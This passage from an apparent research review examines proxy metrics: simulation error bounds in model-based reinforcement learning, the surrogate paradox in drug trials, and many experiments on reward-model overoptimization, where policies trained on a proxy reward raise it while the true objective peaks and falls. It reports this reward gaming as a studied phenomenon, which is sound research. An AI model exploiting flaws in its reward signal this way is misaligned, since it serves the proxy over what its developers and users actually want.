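Other versions avoid the density ratio by measuring how far the learner's policy is from the one that collected the data. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* quotes a bound with one term for the model's error on the recorded behavior and another for the KL divergence between the two policies. For γ = 0.99, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible value unless that divergence is below about 0.00001 nats in every state. A policy that close could hardly improve on the recorded behavior, and improving on it is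 usually the point of training.

Shorter simulations help much more. The lemma's limit over H steps without discounting is δH(H−1)/2. With δ = 1%, that is 4.5% of the largest possible return for 10 steps and about 50% for 100. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this growth is why some methods simulate fewer than 10 steps at a time.

A lower test error thus lowers an upper bound that may be far above the actual error, so the simulator with the lower test error is not necessarily better for planning. Lambert and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment is consistent with this.

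Dann and colleagues propose searching for the damaging states instead of waiting for them to appear in a test set. They train a policy in the real environment and reward it at each step with the simulator's prediction error. They prove that the gap for every policy is at most the largest error any policy can collect, times a constant for how steeply value changes between states. The search needs access to the real environment. The limit must also be calculated from the best possible error-seeking policy, so a weak search that finds little error does not show that the gap is small.

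### The surrogate paradox

Wide coverage does not help when the correlation in the data has the wrong cause. Hospital records may cover every sort of patient and still be a poor guide to what a new drug will do. The result can be the surrogate paradox, in which a drug improves a surrogate that correlates well with the outcome but still harms patients. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways this can happen: a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate, confounding, and benefits that go to the wrong patients.

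An invented heart drug shows the direct effect. Of patients with a certain arrhythmia (a disturbed heart rhythm), 6% die within a year, compared with 2% of patients without it. The drug suppresses the arrhythmia in 80% of those who have it, so the surrogate predicts a death rate of

0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.8%.

But the drug also has a toxic effect, unrelated to the arrhythmia, that adds 5 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death. As a result, 7.8% of patients die with treatment, compared with 6% without it. Arrhythmia is still correlated with death among treated patients, since 11% of those who still have it die, compared with 7% of those who no longer do. These figures are invented, but drugs that suppressed arrhythmias did increase deaths in the CAST trial.

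*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that whether a stronger drug is more harmful depends on whether toxicity grows with the effect on the surrogate. If every drug of this type adds the same 5 percentage points to the death rate, 7.4% of patients die on a drug that suppresses 90% of arrhythmias, so the stronger drug is still less harmful. If toxicity grows in proportion to suppression, 8.0% die on the stronger drug, and a company that screened compounds for suppression would select the more lethal ones.

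Under confounding, a third factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose half of all patients have scarred heart muscle, and 7% of these patients die, compared with 1% of the others, whether or not they have the arrhythmia. Five in six scarred patients have the arrhythmia, compared with one in six of the others. The records again show 6% deaths with the arrhythmia and 2% without, although the arrhythmia causes no deaths. Suppressing it therefore prevents none, and any side effect makes the drug harmful on balance. A randomized trial does not remove this confounding, because it assigns the drug at random but not the arrhythmia.

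The remaining way for a drug to improve a surrogate but worsen survival requires neither confounding nor a direct effect of the drug on survival. Suppose every patient has a 2% baseline risk of death. The arrhythmia is harmless in four out of five patients and adds 20 percentage points to the risk in the fifth, so 6% would die if everyone had it and 2% if no one did. Without treatment, only the patients it doesn't harm have it. The drug cures them but causes the arrhythmia in the other fifth of patients. The share of patients with the arrhythmia falls from 80% to 20%, while deaths rise from 2% to 6%. Researchers cannot detect this from average effects, because the drug reduces the arrhythmia on average and preventing the arrhythmia improves survival on average.

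Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, derived conditions on observed data that rule out the surrogate paradox. These conditions are nearly as weak as possible, because whenever they fail, the same data could have come from a process that produces the paradox.

### What the Prentice criteria require

The best-known formal standard for surrogates is much stricter than correlation. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "the treatments do not differ" is also a valid test of the same hypothesis for the true outcome. He turned the definition into two conditions. Let λ be the death rate at time t, S(t) the patient's surrogate measurements up to then and x the treatment:

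λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t)),

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t).

The first condition is that the treatment gives no further information about the risk of death once the patient's surrogate history is known. The second is that the surrogate is related to that risk. Prentice also had to exclude treatments that change the surrogate in several ways whose effects on average risk exactly cancel.

The toxic heart drug meets the second condition but not the first. Among patients without the arrhythmia, 2% of those who are untreated die, compared with 7% of those whose arrhythmia the drug has suppressed.

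The first condition is hard to satisfy even in theory. Prentice considered "advanced breast cancer" as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. The category must meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that cancers outside it cause hardly any deaths, but narrow enough that, once a woman is in it, her risk no longer depends on whether she was screened.

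The conditions also apply only to the treatments under comparison. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs. This is the main weakness for someone choosing a metric in advance, because checking the first condition takes data on deaths under the treatment in question, the same data the surrogate was supposed to replace. The earlier records contain no patients on a new drug, so coverage fails and the density ratio is infinite. Extending a surrogate to a new drug therefore depends on a biological argument that it works by the same mechanism as the earlier drugs. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogates.

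Passing the test does not prove causation either. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues note that the test ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. *Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that surrogates can meet several formal definitions and still allow the paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate causes a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The standard is still influential. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes regulatory validation as requiring trial evidence that the surrogate fully captures the treatment's effect on the outcome.

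### The learner: reward variance

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to the difference between ranking and separation. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. *Reward variance* measures how far apart the scores are among responses that the current policy is likely to produce:

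Var[r(y)] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²], with y and y′ drawn from the policy.

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, make a response more probable according to how far its score exceeds the average. In the simplest case, a *tabular* policy, each response y has its own adjustable number, and probabilities depend on these numbers through the softmax function. Without a KL penalty, the number for y changes at the rate

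π(y) × (r(y) − average r).

A response's number thus changes quickly only if the response is reasonably probable and its score is clearly above or below average.

Suppose a policy gives one of two answers, a good one and a bad one, with equal probability. Reward model A scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and uses the rest of its scale for answers the policy almost never gives. Reward model B scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly, but the reward variance is 0.000025 under A and 0.25 under B. In this small case, training with A takes 100 times as long.

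Razin and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a general lower limit. The time until the expected reward has risen by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts, and the constant depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the length of the outputs and the network. The limit applies to both the proxy reward and the true reward. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new part of the proof is that higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot recover quickly. Lowering the variance 10,000-fold raises the limit only about 22-fold, but actual training can be much slower than the limit, as the example with two answers shows.

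Theorem 2 shows that for any initial tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the true reward quickly by scoring one good response far above all others. The time needed depends mainly on that response's initial probability. Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly. Best-of-n sampling is an exception because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

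To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of *on-policy* responses, from the initial policy, and *off-policy* responses, from an existing dataset. They built a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order, and put all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
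|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the proxies even worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

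These coefficients are based on a handful of reward models. The five trained proxies rank in the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so only the artificial model separates the two measures. The experiment is good evidence that off-policy accuracy can mislead and that very low variance slows training, but weaker evidence that variance predicts better than on-policy accuracy among reward models developers would actually build.

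The theory assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples. This difference matters when trying to speed up training by multiplying all scores by 100. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, rescaling would make training with reward model A as fast as training with B. With sampled gradients, it also amplifies the noise, and in preliminary experiments rescaling did not change the pattern.

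Two later papers build on the idea. *p1* (2026) studies a learner that searches for better system prompts (standing instructions to a model) without changing the model's parameters. Across ten competition mathematics problems, the gain in training reward rose roughly linearly with the variance of the reward between candidate prompts. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards, citing Razin and colleagues' theorems, and reports faster training and better results. But noise that averages to zero does not change the exact policy gradient, so those theorems do not explain the improvement.

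Reward variance indicates how fast the proxy reward will rise, but not whether the true reward will rise with it. Razin and colleagues found that with long enough training on a proxy, the true reward leveled off before the proxy reward did and sometimes fell. They also trained several policies with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the initial policy.

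Theorem 3 shows that this dependence can be extreme for tabular policies. Suppose responses a and b are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to a and the other only to b. A policy that sometimes produces a but almost never b improves quickly under the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly under the second. The order is reversed for a policy that sometimes produces b but almost never a, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward. A score computed without the policy gives only one ranking of the reward models, so it cannot rank them correctly for all policies, however large or carefully labeled the test set. Reward variance avoids this limit, and measuring it takes only samples from the initial policy and their proxy scores, with no human labels or training run.

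## Experiments on reward models with a known true objective

Researchers must be able to measure the true objective throughout training to find out which static scores predict the outcome of optimization. Human judges are too expensive for this and cannot give numerical scores fast enough to keep up with a training run. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier work on overoptimization therefore used a synthetic objective as the ground truth.

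### The gold-model design

Gao and colleagues introduced the design that most later experiments copy. It has four steps:

1. The initial policy writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and a large gold reward model decides which response in each pair is better.
2. The researchers train smaller proxy reward models on these comparisons, as a developer would on human labels.
3. A learner optimizes against one of the proxies and never sees a gold score.
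4. The researchers score the learner's outputs with both models at every stage.

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses without noise, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. A tenth of the pairs served as a static test set. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to reflect real conditions, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture fully.

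One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

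### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let R be the average gold score, with the initial policy at zero. Gao and colleagues fitted

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal failure, which occurs as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on.

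The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score equals βd. It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Here is an invented case of the second formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.4:

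| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The peak's location is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. A developer who knew both constants could stop at the peak, but refitting them requires gold scores.

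Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold near the start of training. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

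### What moves the curves

Larger proxy reward models did better. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α could be used for all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave clearly better results. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, a gap Aouad and colleagues later addressed with their √(log M) law.

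Gao and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that two reward models with the same loss on the held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, even if one is small and trained on much data and the other is large and trained on little. The gold scores at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. These were close to the best possible conditions for a static score such as held-out loss, since the proxies shared an architecture and a source of labels and differed only in size and amount of training data.

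Policy size mattered less than one might expect, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

More surprisingly, adding a KL penalty, a standard safeguard, raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested it with only one policy size and one proxy size.

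Another safeguard is to repeat the whole process, collecting new comparisons on the trained policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This is k times the gain from a single round of length d/k, because the calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the process over four rounds, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 70 and 160 million. The proxies became more robust from round to round, and training each new one on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. But the gains did not simply add up. For most variants they shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth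 under every variant.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It treats the policy as its own reward model, with the implicit reward

r(x, y) = b × log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response and π₀ the starting policy. Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and a larger b keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

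Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reported the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven values of b for each method. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Under weak constraints, most models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest hardly declined at all under IPO.

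Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate, but do not favor the reinforcement learning formula over the best-of-n formula.

The static score, which was the implicit reward's accuracy at picking out the preferred response, had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

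Rafailov and colleagues argue that this happens because the comparisons don't determine a single policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain only two comparisons, both between the first and second, with opposite results. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of those two responses. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimizes the loss, but so does one that always gives the third response. The researchers also found that, in a small artificial environment, all three algorithms moved probability to sequences outside the data.

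People labeled the training comparisons in this experiment, but GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could reflect a difference between GPT-4's preferences and the labelers'.

### Accuracy as a predictor

Gao and colleagues described how the score on the true objective changes under optimization. Wen and colleagues used the same kind of experiment to test how well a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts that change. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, or true objective, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 proxy-gold pairs. They optimized against the proxies using best-of-1,280 sampling and PPO without a KL penalty.

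To compare results across gold models with different scales, they defined the *normalized drop ratio*:

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average gold score, π₀ the initial policy, π the policy optimized against the proxy, and π\* the policy optimized against the gold model with the same settings. Suppose the initial policy scores 1.0, training on the gold model raises this to 3.0, and training on the proxy raises it to 2.5. The ratio is then 0.75, meaning that training on the proxy achieved three quarters of the gain from training on the gold model. A higher ratio is better, despite its name, and a negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse than the initial one.

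The Spearman (rank) correlation of accuracy with this ratio was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO, so accuracy was informative, and more so for best-of-n, the gentler method. Accuracy was less reliable for identifying which proxy would produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues gave the policy from the most accurate proxy a score of 1 if it came first, 1/2 if it came second and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while a policy that always came second would get 0.50.

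Even these figures are not reliable to three decimal places. In a later comparison of KL penalties with the same reward models, the correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.484 instead of 0.610. It rose to 0.669 with a moderate penalty, but the score for picking the winner fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

Wen and colleagues then varied the static test itself:

- **Source of the responses.** Taking the test responses from the policy being optimized did not consistently help. The correlation was 0.644 for best-of-n and 0.648 for PPO.
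- **Quality of the responses.** The most informative pairs for best-of-n set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good response against a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further into high-scoring territory.
- **Number of responses per prompt.** Going from two to five raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between resampled test sets, which was about 0.04. For a fixed number of human comparisons, the advantage faded quickly for best-of-n, and there was no significant one for PPO.
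- **Calibration.** Expected calibration error measures whether a reward model is right as often as its score differences imply. Its correlation with the outcome was only 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO.

The result for calibration makes sense for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores and not their size.

The clearest evidence against relying on accuracy is how the gold score changes as n increases. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as gold, the gold score rose and then stayed nearly level for the proxies. When the model trained with 15% of labels flipped served as gold, the gold score declined for nearly all of them, although the proxy-gold pairs had similar accuracy. Independent normal noise cannot produce such a decline, so at least some of these proxies made more harmful errors, and accuracy did not show which ones.

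### Flipped labels and real reward models

Flipping labels at random damages preference data only mildly. If 15% of labels are wrong regardless of content, the labels still favor the better response 85% of the time, so a reward model with enough data would learn the right ranking. Real preference data also contain systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers, and more data of the same kind only reinforces them. Wen and colleagues' ten models may therefore differ mainly in how noisy they are, the kind of difference accuracy measures best.

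In their appendix, Wen and colleagues also compared reward models that differed in the amount of training data instead of the share of flipped labels. Accuracy predicted the best-of-n outcome much less well for these models than for models of different sizes. They suspect that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy. Developers face the same difficulty when they choose among several good candidates.

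In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested 13 existing reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of benchmark scores. They trained four language models against each one and measured the gain with a separate reward model, which they treated as the true objective. The rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The two experiments also differ in their policies, training algorithm and gold model, so label flipping may not explain the whole contrast. Still, Shang and colleagues' correlation is the better guide for someone choosing among reward models that other people have built.

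They also suggest that accuracy does so badly partly because some errors help. Suppose the initial policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one. Training on the true reward first shifts probability to the mediocre answer because it comes up more often, and the policy can stay stuck there for a very long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this trap. Other errors are harmless, such as giving a bad answer the wrong score when that score is still below the policy's average.

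Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted accuracy so that a misranked pair does not count as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's current average proxy reward. This version usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with the gain were also below 0.4.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that training on a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Their reward models were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that judged which of two stories was better. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating. The two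 kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

In a separate test, the researchers trained policies with successive versions of one thinking judge. A version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

### How well a gold model stands in for people

A gold model gives a definite true score for every response and is practical to run many times. Wen and colleagues sampled and scored about 35 million responses for their best-of-n results alone, more than any panel of human judges could score. Nobody could have fitted the curves or compared dozens of static metrics without that many scores.

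But the gold model is a neural network with flaws. In the riddle, it gave the pothole answer a higher score than "A sponge". This counts as correct within the experiment, because the gold score is the truth by definition, but a policy's gold score can rise without its output pleasing a human reader. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy opened with the same line.

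The gold model is also often closely related to the proxies. If they share a weakness, such as scoring confident-sounding answers too highly, a learner can exploit it without lowering the gold score, and the experiment will understate overoptimization. Gao and colleagues give the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Wen and colleagues started all their gold models and flipped-label proxies from the same language model.

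A gold model that shares an origin with the proxies can also favor one proxy over another. Raychev and colleagues' gold model was an answer-only judge from the same model family as the proxies. When a different, larger judge compared the resulting stories, those from policies trained with answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference. This objection applies less to the result for the two versions of the thinking judge, since both reasoned before answering, but that result is a single comparison.

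*AlpacaFarm* (2023), the best check against real people, ran the same training methods with human and with simulated preferences. Under human preferences, the win rate also rose and then fell as the proxy score increased, so overoptimization is not an artifact of gold models. A simulation with 13 varied annotators and added label noise reproduced the pattern. A simulation with a single GPT-4 annotator did not, and it made the methods seem safe to optimize for much longer than they were. Yet the single annotator agreed with the human majority more often than the 13 varied ones did.

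*AlpacaFarm* attributes overoptimization to variation in human judgments, which makes the reward model worse. The GPT-4 annotator disagreed with its own majority vote about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Noise cannot be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with noise-free labels and proxies smaller than the gold model. But experiments with a gold model that matches human choices well can still give a wrong estimate of how far a developer can safely optimize. It is therefore safer to assume that performance on human preferences will also peak than that it will peak at the KL divergence found in any one experiment.

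## Reward-model benchmarks tested by the policies they train

Developers often choose a reward model from a public leaderboard. *RewardBench*, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, was the first widely used one. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse response, and it measures pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model scores the better response higher. Several teams have trained a policy with each of several reward models to check whether high benchmark scores lead to good policies.

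### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran this test with people as the judges (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their experiment had four steps:

1. The chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Most prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.
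2. Nine reward models each scored all 128,000 responses. For each prompt, the response with the highest score became the "preferred" one, and a response of random rank became the "rejected" one.
3. The researchers trained nine copies of the chatbot with DPO, one on each reward model's choices.
4. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine copies and three untuned models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes.

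The static test used 16,038 earlier votes from the same website on responses by 20 other chatbots.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Arena Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *None (untuned chatbot)* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
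| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Arena Scores work like chess ratings, so the best policy's 38-point lead over the untuned chatbot means that people would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine policies scored below the untuned chatbot, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Training with those four reward models, which included by far the largest of the nine, therefore brought no measurable gain.

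Accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena Scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the categories of prompt where each reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one category.

Metrics that aggregate over many votes were much worse at predicting how the trained policies would perform. How closely a reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots matched the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the outcome. Skywork-Gemma-27B's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the voters', but the model had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it was no better than the untuned chatbot. Averaging over thousands of comparisons cancels errors in the metric, but those errors remain in the training pairs.

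Accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. A rule that always picks the longer response gets 59.8% of the pairs right, a higher accuracy than three of the nine reward models. One of those three, OffsetBias-8B, trained the fourth-best policy.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.95. Even this interval is optimistic, because Frick and colleagues picked the best predictor from a large grid of metrics and prompt categories. If someone compared 20 random metrics with the outcomes for nine models, the highest correlation would exceed 0.6 more than half the time.

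The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models. The overall accuracies in the table have a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena Scores, but only 0.28 among the seven reward models built by other teams. Four of the benchmark's authors also worked on Athene, though this doesn't make the votes less valid.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. This is weak evidence against RewardBench, because Frick and colleagues chose the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and the remaining differences between those scores carry little information.

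### Best-of-n and PPO with the same benchmark

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% on these.

One study tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Benchmark score and average task performance had a correlation of 0.87, with an interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.91. The interval is somewhat too narrow because many of the reward models were variants the team had trained from the same few base models. Best-of-16 sampling is also weak optimization, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats.

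The relationship was much weaker under PPO. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. The initial policy, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family, averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised the policy's average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. Malik and colleagues scored each run by its best intermediate checkpoint, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed at its peak. This may have made the reward models seem more alike than they were.

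That plateau applied only to reward models that matched the policy. Results were much worse when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, or learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Even a slight mismatch could cause problems. Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the same base model, yet reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained the Tulu policy badly. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap.

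This agrees with Razin and colleagues' theorem that no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who use PPO copy the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model and apply it to a model related to the policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes out its reasons before naming the better response. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO under the same settings. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the RRM-32B-trained policy's performance collapsed, while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science,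 programming and general conversation.

Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the written reasons. In their illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and the other is cold and clinical. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic one, but because it has a bulleted list. They call this *spurious correctness* and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. The *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs with both the right verdict and matching reasons:

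fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy: RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Spurious correctness: RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Fidelity: Qwen3-14B | 44.5% | 70.2% | 41.1% |
| Fidelity: RRM-32B | 30.6% | 56.0% | 24.5% |

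PPE is Frick and colleagues' benchmark. PPO uses only the reward model's verdict, so bad reasons do no direct harm, but they can indicate which features the verdict depends on. If responses with lists win comparisons, the policy can earn reward by writing lists. Ordinary test pairs would not reveal this, because the better response is often the one with the list.

Across the reward models tested, the correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's average performance was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while for fidelity it was 0.92 to 0.96. But the comparison covers only seven reward models, which are RRM-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and two further-trained versions of each Qwen model. Most of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Accuracy thus predicted policy performance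 fairly well among the six related Qwen models, but it did not predict that training with RRM-32B would ruin the policy.

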